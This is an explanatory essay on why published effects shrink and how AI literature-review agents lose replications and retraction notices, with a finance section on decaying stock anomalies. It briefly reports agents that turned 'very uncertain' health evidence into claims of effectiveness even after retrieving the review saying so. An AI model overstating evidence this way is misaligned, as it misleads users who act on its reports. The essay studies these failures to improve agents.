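# Should AI literature-review agents warn that a published effect has probably shrunk?

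## Why a published effect may be larger than the one a user gets

A literature-review agent is an AI system that searches for studies, reads some of them and writes a cited answer or report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, runs a similar platform called Asta. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 200,000 queries to two of Asta's tools. They found that people treated the system as a research partner, asking it, for example, to draft text and identify gaps in the research.

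Some users will act on what the agent writes. An investor might ask whether shares that rose over the past year tend to beat the market in the following month, and by how much. A manager might ask whether text-message reminders would get more staff to take up a free health check. An engineer might ask whether a new training method would make the company's language model more accurate. Suppose the agent finds a well-known paper with a clear positive result for each question: an extra 1% a month for the shares, 8 more people in every hundred taking up the health check, and 3 more points on a benchmark for the model.

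Those numbers are published effects, meaning the size of an effect as a paper first reported it. The investor, however, needs to know the return from next month onwards, the manager needs the uptake in one particular set of offices, and the engineer needs the gain on one particular model. In finance, psychology and machine learning, later estimates are often smaller than the published effect. Here, "decay" means the amount by which a later estimate falls short of the published effect, whatever the cause.

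### Effect size, chance and replication

An effect size measures how much difference something makes. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the medical-review organisation Cochrane, divides the common measures into differences (8 more people in a hundred) and ratios (uptake rises by a fifth). When studies use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. The result is a standardized mean difference, and the best-known version is Cohen's *d*. A *d* of 0.2 means the two averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart.

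A different sample of people, or of months, would have given a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value through chance alone, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which usually means the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero.

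Statistical significance doesn't mean that an effect is large or likely to replicate, but many trained readers think it does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret such results. Common errors included taking the p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true, treating it as a forecast of replication, and confusing significance with practical importance. An agent that copies the word "significant" into its answer can therefore mislead the manager even if everything it says is true.

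A replication repeats all or part of an earlier study to compare the findings. A meta-analysis combines the results of two or more studies statistically, usually as a weighted average. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common method, in which each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so a study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. The average is more precise than any single study in it but not necessarily closer to the truth, because it includes only favourable results if the disappointing ones were never published. Deeks and colleagues warn that meta-analyses can "mislead seriously" if reviewers neglect such reporting biases.

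### Three causes of decay

Protzko and Schooler (2017), in *Decline Effects*, sorted shrinking effects into four types by what the true effect was when researchers first reported it. Someone who wants to use the result needs to distinguish only three causes, because the "false positive" and "inflated" types both mostly describe estimates that were too large when published.

Selection inflation is the part of decay that arises because large or significant estimates were more likely to be published, so the true effect was never as large as the published one. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives an example where the true effect is a *d* of 0.20 and the study has 33 people in each group. The standard error is then about 0.25, and an estimate must reach about 0.49 to be significant, so a study that estimated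 the effect at exactly 0.20 would not be significant. Only about one study in eight would reach significance, and all of those would overestimate the effect or, very rarely, get its direction wrong.

The general rule has a proof. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, worked with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect:

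$$\frac{E\left(|b| \;\middle|\; |b|>1.96\,se\right)}{|\beta|}$$

Here *b* is the estimate, *se* its standard error and *β* the true effect. The ratio is always above 1. It depends only on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error, and it grows as studies get weaker. In the example with 33 people per group, their formula gives an average significant estimate of about three times the true effect. They also divided each of more than a million estimates from the medical literature of 1976 to 2019 by its standard error and plotted the results. The plot showed a striking shortage of values between −2 and 2, the range where results are not significant.

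This can happen without anyone cheating. Journals and authors can both apply the filter by preferring significant results, and van Zwet and Cator point out that readers also apply it when they attend only to promising findings. An agent adds another filter if it picks the most striking of ten studies to answer the engineer.

Real change is the part of decay that occurs because the effect itself shrank after the study. Protzko and Schooler cite surveys in which White American students readily attributed negative traits to African Americans in the 1930s, and did so less in each later round up to the 1980s. Some of the fall reflected a growing reluctance to voice such views, but endorsement still declined after researchers allowed for that. The 1930s survey was right at the time but is now out of date, as a stock-return pattern may be once enough investors trade on it.

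Transfer loss arises because the user's setting differs from the study's. Protzko and Schooler's clearest case is an online game in which players gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly. The original researchers then failed to repeat their result. By then, many online participants had played so many economic games (some had played thousands) that time pressure no longer affected how much they gave. When the researchers recruited only newcomers, the effect came back.

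The right correction depends on the cause. With selection inflation, the agent should give a smaller number to every user, in every year. The usual method is shrinkage, a calculated reduction of the published estimate towards a more plausible value. With real change, the agent should tell the investor what the pattern earned in the original years and what it has earned recently, because an average over both periods would describe neither. With transfer loss, the published figure may still be accurate for some users, so the agent should describe the people and workplaces in the study to the manager. Telling the manager to halve the number would be a mistake if the manager's offices closely resemble the ones in the paper.

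These causes can also compound. Suppose only 60% of a published effect was ever real because selection inflated it, a third of that has since faded, and the effect in the user's setting is half what it would be in the study's. The user would then get about a fifth of the published effect (0.6 × 0.67 × 0.5). A replication run ten years later on a different population already reflects all three losses, so an agent that discounted its result further for age would count the same loss twice.

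Often nobody knows which cause is at work. The measured benefit of antipsychotic drugs over placebo fell steadily in trials between 1993 and 2006, and Protzko and Schooler report that investigators proposed repeat participants, patient characteristics, trial sites and trial design as explanations without settling on any. Some cases don't fit any of the three causes neatly. Facilitated communication, in which a helper guided a nonverbal patient's hand over a keyboard, seemed to work until experimenters showed the helper and the patient different pictures and the typed answers matched the helper's picture. The apparent effect came from a flawed method rather than from selection, but the advice to a user is the same as for an effect that never existed.

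### The retained share

The retained share is the later estimate divided by the published effect. Held, Micheloud and Pawel (2020), in *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size*, call this ratio the "relative effect size" and work through an experiment that Pyc and Rawson published in 2010. The original estimate was 0.40 on a transformed correlation scale and the replication estimate was 0.15, so the retained share was 0.38. The replication was still more statistically significant than the original, with a one-sided p-value of 0.004 against 0.011, because its standard error was much smaller. Reporting only that the finding replicated would be defensible, but it would hide the loss of more than 60% of the effect.

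A share from a single pair of studies is rough. The 95% confidence interval around Pyc and Rawson's original estimate, the range of values reasonably compatible with their data, ran from 0.05 to 0.74, so the 0.38 could easily have been quite different. Shares can also exceed 1, because some effects grow. In intelligence research, declines outnumber increases by about two to one, according to *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous*.

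The average shrinkage across studies depends on how it is calculated. Suppose two papers report effects of 0.2 and 0.8, and both replications find 0.2. The replication effects are 1 and 0.25 times the originals, which averages to about 0.63. Dividing the mean replication effect by the mean original effect, as *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) does for significant results, gives 0.4. *Decline effects, statistical artifacts, and a meta-analytic paradox* describes a subtler problem. Analysts often define the direction of the original effect as positive. Every original effect is then positive, while replications can fall on either side of zero, so effects appear to decline even if nobody selected which results to report.

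Retained shares are even harder to compare across fields. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) covered 49 large replication projects and 97 methodological papers and identified 50 metrics, each suited to a distinct question. A finance researcher typically measures the return of the same trading rule out-of-sample, on data the original study did not use. If those data come from a later period, the retained share reflects both selection inflation and real change. A psychologist recruits new participants and follows the old procedure. In machine learning, the new element may be a fresh test set or a competing method that has now been tuned properly. A retained share of 0.5 therefore measures different things for an investor and an engineer, and an agent should not apply a share from one field to another.

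### Where an agent can lose the evidence

Suppose a large replication found that the manager's reminders had a third of the originally published effect. Whether the manager hears of it depends on a series of steps by the agent. Agents differ in design, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes them as converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Here we divide the work into five stages: search, choose, open, extract and write.

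*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search stage in which the agent sends queries to a search engine and gets back a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets. A query that uses a famous paper's wording will tend to return that paper and articles that praise it. A large replication may never appear on the list unless the agent also searches for replications or for the names that later authors gave the effect. Yu and colleagues count weak queries and stopping too early among the recurrent failures.

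The agent next chooses which results to pursue, and this choice tends to favour the original study over a replication. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that language models strongly favour highly cited papers when they supply references from memory. A replication is always newer than the original and usually has fewer citations. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that most of the models it tested cited older work than human authors did. The gap was widest for citations that contrast with a claim, which is how a failed replication would normally be cited.

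An agent may be unable to read a paper it has chosen, because publishers' paywalls and blocks on automated visitors stop many attempts. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a university library login roughly doubled what one agent found. Without the full text, an agent may rely on the abstract. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) notes that abstracts state the main result and often omit other critical details. The omissions are likely to include the number of outcomes the researchers tried, or the group in which the reminders had no effect.

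Extraction narrows the material further. In the system that *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) describes, a ranking model keeps the 50 best passages, a language model extracts the quotes relevant to the user's question, and the system groups these by theme and writes the report section by section. The system keeps a sentence such as "reminders raised uptake by 8 points" because it matches the manager's question, but it may drop the standard error, which appears in a table some pages later. If a planned section has no quotes, the model writes it from what it learned in training, where the original claim probably appeared more often than its correction.

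An agent can leave out a finding's caveats even when it has retrieved the right paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists this as one way synthesis fails, and says a trustworthy synthesis should separate independently reproduced results from findings that only one laboratory supports. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) examined logs of agents answering health questions and found agents turning "very uncertain" evidence into claims of effectiveness, sometimes after they had retrieved the review that called it uncertain.

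If the agent misses a replication at an early stage, the finished answer doesn't show it. The manager sees a fluent paragraph with a real citation and a correctly copied number, whether the agent weighed the replication and rejected it or never found it.

One remedy is a decay flag, a statement in the agent's answer that the published effect is probably larger than the one the user will get, and why. The agent needs a rule for when to add one. It could flag every published effect by default, but *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out that the exaggeration holds on average and that any particular result may well be close to the correct size, so a blanket flag would sometimes lead users to distrust an accurate number. It could flag an effect only under certain conditions, for instance when a replication has found a smaller effect, or when the original study was weak and nobody has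 repeated it. Or it could wait until someone asks, which assumes that the investor, the manager and the engineer already suspect that published effects tend to shrink.

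## Finding replications, retractions and newer reviews

Once the agent has the original paper on text-message reminders, it needs to find out what happened afterwards. Other researchers may have repeated the procedure on new people, which is a direct replication. The journal may have corrected the paper or retracted (formally withdrawn) it. A newer meta-analysis may have pooled its results with those of twenty other trials. For the investor, the later evidence may be an updated file of monthly returns, and for the engineer it may be a leaderboard on which someone has rerun the method. The agent has to search for each of these separately.

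### Databases and their gaps

Replications often appear as preprints, in different journals from the originals, or inside papers that cover more than a hundred studies, according to FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research. A paper that large is unlikely to mention reminders in its title. FORRT therefore runs two databases that link originals to their replications. The larger one, FLoRA, holds over 2,100 pairs, with another 1,000 awaiting validation, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* FLoRA accepts work from any field but stores no statistics. The older FORRT Replication Database, FReD, does store them, and it holds more than 1,000 coded replications, according to *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* (Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo, 2026). An agent could use FLoRA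 to learn that a replication exists and FReD, if the pair is there too, to calculate the retained share.

Both miss a great deal. According to FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence*, a study qualifies for FLoRA only if its authors call it a replication before they report results and name the study they are repeating. A finance paper that recalculates an old trading rule while proposing a new one would probably not qualify, nor would a machine-learning paper that reruns a rival's method as a baseline. Even in psychology, replicability is unknown for over 95% of research, according to Röseler and colleagues. Most lookups will therefore find no entry, and the agent can't infer anything about the effect from that. It also can't use the failure rate among the entries to estimate the rate for other studies, because researchers don't choose studies to replicate at random.

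An agent could also use a citation-classification service such as scite, which labels citations by whether the citing text supports a claim, disputes it or only mentions it. The agent could then go straight to the citations that dispute the claim. However, the labels depend on how the citing paper is worded, and a replication that found a third of the original effect may describe its result as consistent with the original.

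Retractions are easier to trace because publishers issue formal notices. The blog Retraction Watch built a database of them by hand, which was later taken over by Crossref, the organisation that registers permanent identifiers for journal articles. Publishers also report retractions to Crossref directly. Tesseract Academy compared the two records and found 80,705 papers listed as retracted in at least one, but only 58,449 (72%) in both. More than 20,000 appear only in the publishers' reports. Publishers can also mark papers as retracted by mistake. A June 2026 thread on Crossref's forum concerned 18 Elsevier articles for which this may have happened. An agent should therefore check both records and then read the retraction notice.

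### Tests on retracted papers

Retractions are a convenient way to test whether an AI system notices that a paper no longer stands, because they are on record. Models without search can rely only on what they learned in training, and they do badly. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models, which can run offline, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. The papers had all received heavy media attention and been retracted before October 2023, so the models' training data could easily have included the news. Asked directly whether each paper had been retracted, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B answered yes for 29 (18%), Google's Gemma 3 for 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 for 19 (12%). When the models gave details with a yes answer, the details were usually wrong.

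Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested this less directly in an earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* They had GPT-4o mini rate the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each, again from the title and abstract and without web search. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged at least 3 on a scale where 4 means world-leading. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the answers were favourable. The model agreed that an early cheetah species had existed, although the species was known only from a forged fossil and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. It was more careful with some claims about COVID-19, perhaps because its developers had added safeguards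 there.

The models in these studies seldom recalled that a paper had been retracted, but two accidents suggest that they could use a retraction notice when it was in the text they were given. Thelwall and colleagues had mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and the model gave those papers average scores of just 1.01 and 1.13. In the 2026 study, three papers in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models recognised them in eight of nine attempts. For an agent with search, much therefore depends on whether the text it reads includes the notice.

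Results for online chatbots are mixed. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?" The retracted paper was therefore the correct answer, but it needed a warning. ChatGPT-4o relied on a retracted paper in 74 answers and recognised the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 did so in 69 answers and recognised the retraction in 32. (These figures are from the study's table; its text differs slightly for ChatGPT and in one place gives 53 uses for Grok.) DeepSeek-V3 found only one of the papers and invented references in 82 answers. The study doesn't separate answers that used a web search from those given from memory, so it can't show how much searching helped.

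The manager would ask about reminders in general, not about a particular paper. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) included questions of that kind in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which tested nine free online tools in mid-2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed for research, did so for none. On the two topic questions, Microsoft Copilot presented the fewest retracted papers without warning (2) and SciSpace the most (8). A low number doesn't show that a tool checks for retractions, because it may not have found the papers at all.

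Adding retraction data can quickly reduce how often a tool cites retracted papers. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes a June 2025 test in which journalists asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited only 5. Tools may also flag a retracted paper more easily if it is well known. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay found that several tools, including Ai2's, flagged one retracted paper, but wondered whether the test was too easy because critics had discussed that paper so widely.

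Agents can also wrongly flag sound papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list mixed retracted and valid papers by Joachim Boldt, who has a very large number of retractions, with papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots caught fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly identified almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers, apparently because of his record. An agent that warned about an effect because of its author's reputation would make the same mistake.

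By December 2026 every system in these tests was more than a year old, and current agents may well do better. But even a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent can tell when an effect has shrunk. Journals retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and serious mistakes, and the first three can leave the finding intact. They don't normally retract a paper because someone later measured a smaller effect. If a large replication finds a third of the reminder effect, the original stays in the journal unmarked, which is right if its authors honestly reported what they saw. Many papers under suspicion are unmarked too. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on the discussion site PubPeer, only 21.5% of which were ever corrected. An agent can find a retraction by looking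 up the paper's own record, but a replication is in a separate paper.

An agent could also try to judge for itself whether the original study was weak. When Thelwall tested the same open-weight models for their ability to find clear errors in ordinary published papers, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the papers in every journal, which is too many for a warning to be useful. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) got further with narrower questions. Its system runs 11 checks on each source, such as whether the paper justifies its sample size and explains missing data. It then multiplies the source's pass rate by a discount for repeating text from earlier sources, and weighs supporting against refuting papers. Across four collections of health research, it scored between 0.53 and 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. The next-best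 method scored 10 to 14 points lower. Checks like these could lower an agent's trust in the original reminder study, but they can't supply the result of a replication that the agent never found.

### Does each stage favour positive results?

Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that do research systematically miss failed replications more often than successful ones. The first two steps of the argument apply to any literature-review agent. First, searches favour supportive papers, because failed studies may use different words from the query or leave the failure out of the abstract. Second, the model turns mixed evidence into a confident story. If a second model scores the drafts, it may prefer the fluent and positive ones.

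Chauhan starts from a "null result gap", defined for the hypotheses *h* in the published literature *L*:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{presented as positive} \mid h \in L) - \Pr(\text{true or replicates} \mid h \in L)$$

For psychology, Chauhan sets the first probability at 0.92 and the second at 0.36, the share of 100 studies that a 2015 project replicated, which leaves a gap of 0.56. Rougher estimates put the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. The measure counts hypotheses and ignores effect sizes, so an effect that replicates at half its published size adds nothing to the gap, even though the user would get only half the expected benefit.

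Other evidence supports the premise that the literature is too positive. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the result. Positive results made up 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the gap could arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is very large. Lee also cites a finding that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results from one set of government-funded experiments, so no search procedure can retrieve them.

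The next step in Chauhan's argument is much weaker. It assigns a multiplier to retrieval, writing and judging, and calls the product the amplification index:

$$A_\Delta = \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \alpha_3 = 1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. The 1.4 for retrieval rests partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. That study measured what authors and journals did, so its effect is already in the gap that the index is supposed to amplify. Chauhan calls the values first-order estimates and shows that smaller ones, 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, still give a product of 1.52. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't represent a stage that reduces the bias, such as an agent's search specifically for failed replications.

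It is also unclear what the 2.18 multiplies. Chauhan applies it to the psychology gap and gets 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities, and explains that the result is an index of a "saturated" system. If 36% of hypotheses hold up and an agent presents every hypothesis as a success, the gap is 0.64, only 1.14 times the original. Multiplying the odds would make more sense. Odds of 92 positive results to 8 negative ones would rise to about 25 to 1, which would raise the positive share from 92% to 96% and halve the number of negative results the user sees.

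Simple multiplication also treats the stages as independent. Chauhan acknowledges this and suggests that the true amplification may be larger, because a one-sided set of sources encourages confident writing. It could just as well be smaller, because if two of ten relevant papers are failed replications and the search misses both, the writing stage has none left to play down. Researchers could settle this by giving agents a collection of papers with a known mix of positive and null results and counting how many of each remain after every stage. Chauhan calls for tests of this kind. Lee proposes a related one, in which models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials after seeing only successful trials, only failed ones or both. Neither paper reports any results, so the claim that agents amplify the bias remains a plausible hypothesis, with no reliable estimate of the size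 of the effect.

Chauhan also proposes a retraction-aware score for agents:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\max(1,\ \text{citations that support a claim})}$$

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them retracted and unflagged, would score 0.95. Retractions are so rare that Chauhan expects a typical system to score about 0.998 without checking for them, and the score only becomes informative on contested topics. To show why the score is needed, Chauhan says that three chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted papers in the stem-cell test. That figure counts every paper used by at least one chatbot, and it doesn't account for the many answers in which Yao and colleagues found a warning. The score has a more basic limit for detecting effects that have shrunk, because an answer that cites the original reminder study and omits its failed replication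 scores a perfect 1.

### Keeping the right studies

An agent can also find a replication and then leave it out. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this with 422 published meta-analyses, holding back 86 for testing. Each system received a meta-analysis's question and searched 140,585 article records for the studies the human reviewers included. The best search method placed 91.7% of those studies among its top 200 results. When a language model then wrote a report from the 200 titles and abstracts, it named only 48% to 51% of the included studies, depending on the model. GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research, two research agents that ran their own repeated searches, named 30% and 27%. About three-quarters of the studies these two agents named were correct.

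More searching would not have fixed this. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct studies, its reports still named just 48% of them. GPT-5.4 may have read some of the others and left them out for brevity. But another system, which had to decide explicitly whether to include each article, accepted only 49% of the correct ones it had retrieved. Giving GPT-5.4 the reviewers' written criteria barely changed how many correct studies it listed. The systems also matched the direction of the human conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) in only 51% to 62% of cases.

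MetaSyn doesn't measure whether the omitted studies had disappointing results. If an agent drops half the studies at random, its estimate of the effect is still about right on average, but the standard error grows by roughly 40%. If it drops mainly null results, the estimate goes up. Even random omission is dangerous when one large replication outweighs all the other studies, because the agent has an even chance of missing it.

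Two other tests also found that agents miss a lot, though the tests measured different things. The best deep-research agent in *TaxoBench* (2026) retrieved 21% of the papers that experts had cited in surveys of a field, and a retest with newer agents reached 25%. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system built for the narrower task of meta-analysis, recovered five of the seven studies in one human meta-analysis. Of the other two, its search missed one and it couldn't download the full text of the other. Seven studies are too few to give a reliable success rate.

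### A search procedure

These results suggest an order of work for the manager's question:

1. Identify the original paper by its permanent identifier, and find its preprint and any correction. Check both retraction records, and open the notice if there is one, because a paper withdrawn for duplicate publication may still have a sound result.
2. Look the paper up in FLoRA and FReD. Then search the papers that cite it for words such as "replication", "reanalysis" and "registered report", and repeat the search with other names for the effect.
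3. Find the newest meta-analysis and note the date on which its authors stopped searching. In EvidenceAgentBench, a test of research agents, reading the latest review separated good answers from bad. Search separately for studies published after that date.
4. Look for updated data where the effect comes from a series or a benchmark that others maintain.
5. List every candidate study before writing, with a decision to include or exclude it and a reason. Open each included paper, which agents rarely do even with pages they cite, and copy the effect and its standard error.

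The list in the last step addresses the main weakness MetaSyn exposed, because it records any study dropped between search and answer. Running more than one system would also help. Together, the twelve set-ups that Xie and colleagues tested named about 76% of the correct studies, far more than any one did alone.

The agent must also check that later evidence is new. A meta-analysis usually includes the original study, so the two are not independent, and a replication that appears both on its own and inside the meta-analysis should count once. Chauhan describes a newer hazard, "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim and the claim then reappears as confirmation, although nobody has collected any data. The agent also needs to examine why a replication failed. Lee sorts failed replications into those caused by a flawed method, sound studies that found nothing, and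 cases where nobody can tell which. If half the text messages in a replication never arrived, its result would be weak evidence about whether reminders work.

If the agent skips these steps, the manager has only indirect clues that it did. Every source about the effect may be several years old or share an author with the original paper. The headline number may match the original abstract exactly, or the answer may cite a meta-analysis whose search ended before the replication came out. A short search record would make the gap much easier to see. The agent could write, "I found no replication in FLoRA or among the 140 papers that cite this study, but I could not open 12 of them." A colleague who knows of the replication could then check whether it was among the 12, and the manager would know that "no replication found" doesn't mean nobody has tried.

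## Finance: how much of a published return pattern remains

The investor's question is easier to follow up than the manager's, because stock markets produce new data every month. Anyone with a database of share prices can recalculate a published pattern for the years since the original study ended. Finance researchers have done this for hundreds of patterns at once, so an agent has something to report even when nobody has written a follow-up to the paper it found.

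### Anomalies and long-short portfolios

A stock-return anomaly is a tendency for shares with some measurable feature to earn more than standard theories of risk predict. The investor has asked about momentum, the tendency of shares that rose over the past year to keep outperforming. Other anomalies involve features such as profitability or share price relative to accounting value.

Researchers usually measure an anomaly with a long-short portfolio. Each month they rank the shares by the feature, buy the fifth that the pattern favours and sell short the opposite fifth, which means borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the first group gains 1.5% in a month and the second gains 0.5%, the portfolio earns 1%. The published effect is the average monthly return over many years. Papers often give it in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage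 point.

The 1% doesn't quite answer the investor's question, because part of it can come from short-selling the weak shares, and someone who only buys shares won't earn that part. An agent that presents the long-short figure as the amount by which rising shares beat the market is making a mistake, even if the return hasn't shrunk since publication.

### Before and after publication

Most later work on decay builds on McLean and Pontiff (2016), *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They collected 97 predictors from 80 academic papers and calculated each one's long-short return in three periods. The first was the original study's sample, which covered 27 years on average. The second ran from the end of that sample to publication, nearly five years, and the third from publication to 2013, about 13 years. They then estimated the change with a regression:

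$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 S_{it} + \beta_2 P_{it} + e_{it}$$

*R* is the return of predictor *i* in month *t*, and *α* is that predictor's baseline. *S* equals 1 between the end of the sample and publication, *P* equals 1 after publication, and *e* is the remaining noise. The average return in the original samples was 0.582% a month. Returns were lower than this by 0.150 percentage points between the end of the sample and publication (*β*₁) and by 0.337 points after publication (*β*₂), declines of 26% and 58%. The retained shares are therefore 0.74 and 0.42, so the investor's 1% would become 0.42% after publication.

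An agent could get different numbers from the same paper because McLean and Pontiff also list simple averages for the two later periods, 0.402% and 0.264%, which imply declines of 31% and 55%. The simple averages weight every predictor equally, while the regression pools all the months. Either pair of estimates is defensible, but an agent shouldn't mix them.

The period between the end of the original sample and publication helps to separate the causes. If an anomaly looked good only because of luck in the sample, that luck should end with the sample, so selection inflation should show up in full before publication. Few investors have read the paper by then, but drafts circulate, and trading in the affected shares had already picked up. The 26% therefore includes any decay that early readers caused, so it is an upper bound on selection inflation, even counting the kind that comes from data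 mining (trying many features until one appears to work). McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who trade on the published pattern. Their buying pushes up the price of the favoured shares, so later buyers earn less.

The bound depends on the 26% estimate, which is imprecise. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) point out that the periods before publication are short, so the estimate has a standard error of around 10 percentage points. The data are loosely compatible with anything from 0% to 46%.

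McLean and Pontiff found some direct evidence that investors trade on published patterns. After publication, short-selling rose more among shares sold under the strategies than among shares bought, and overall trading volume in both groups rose by about 19%. Returns also fell less where the shares were costly to trade, as one would expect if traders were competing the profits away. A general decline in anomaly returns can't account for all of the drop, because returns after publication were still 53% lower when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month.

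They also found that predictors with higher original returns lost more, roughly in proportion. This could be because traders chose the most profitable patterns or because the largest estimates had benefited most from luck. Returns held up fully in the first year after the sample ended, and the largest falls came in the third and fourth years after publication. These yearly estimates are noisy, but they give an agent no reason to assume that returns drop abruptly at publication.

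### One paper, several estimates

The best-known numbers in this field changed a lot before journal publication. McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft, which has the same title as the final paper, covered 82 predictors and reported declines of about 10% before publication and 35% after. The 10% wasn't statistically different from zero. A later draft covered 95 predictors and reported declines of 25% and 56%, close to the final result.

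The 2013 draft left ten predictors out of its main tests because their patterns were unclear even in the original period. This probably doesn't explain the draft's smaller declines, because the final paper's declines are 28% and 59% even without its own 12 weakest predictors. The added predictors, newer data or other changes in method may have mattered more.

The old versions are still online. The investment website Hedge Fund Alpha hosts both the early draft and the later one, and Bocconi University hosts the January 2013 version, which gives the same 10% and 35%. An agent that relied on an old version would tell the investor to expect 0.65% a month instead of 0.42%, and its citation would be real and name the right authors.

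Summaries can introduce other errors. In a digest for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Wiggins (2016) wrote that returns were 26 and 58 "percentage points" lower, instead of percent. The original average was 0.582% a month, so a fall of 58 percentage points would mean a loss of about 57% a month. Wiggins gives the correct averages further down the same page, so an agent that compared the two statements could catch the mistake.

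### Why replication rates range from 35% to 98%

An agent that checked other studies would find researchers who seem to disagree completely. In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested 452 anomalies while limiting the influence of microcaps, very small companies whose shares are hard to trade in large amounts. They found that 65% of the anomalies failed to reach the usual threshold for significance. Among anomalies based on trading frictions, such as how easily a share changes hands, 96% failed. A stricter threshold, meant to allow for the number of anomalies tested, raised the overall failure rate to 82%.

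By contrast, Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, reproduced 98% of 161 predictors. They included only predictors that the original papers had clearly shown to be significant, and they followed the original methods. In their 2022 review, they argue that only about 26% of the strategies Hou and colleagues tested had been clearly significant in the original papers, so many of the "failures" had no clear published success to reproduce.

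Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, show how much the success rate depends on such choices. They start from the 35% found by Hou and colleagues. A longer sample, 15 more anomalies and different portfolio rules raise it to 55.6%, and dropping anomalies that the original papers hadn't found significant raises it to 61.3%. The largest increase, to 82.4%, comes from testing each portfolio's alpha, the return beyond what its exposure to the overall market explains. A standard correction for testing many anomalies lowers the rate to 75.6%. Their own statistical model, which uses evidence from related anomalies to make each estimate more precise, brings it back to 82.4%, and it stays there when they add data from 93 countries.

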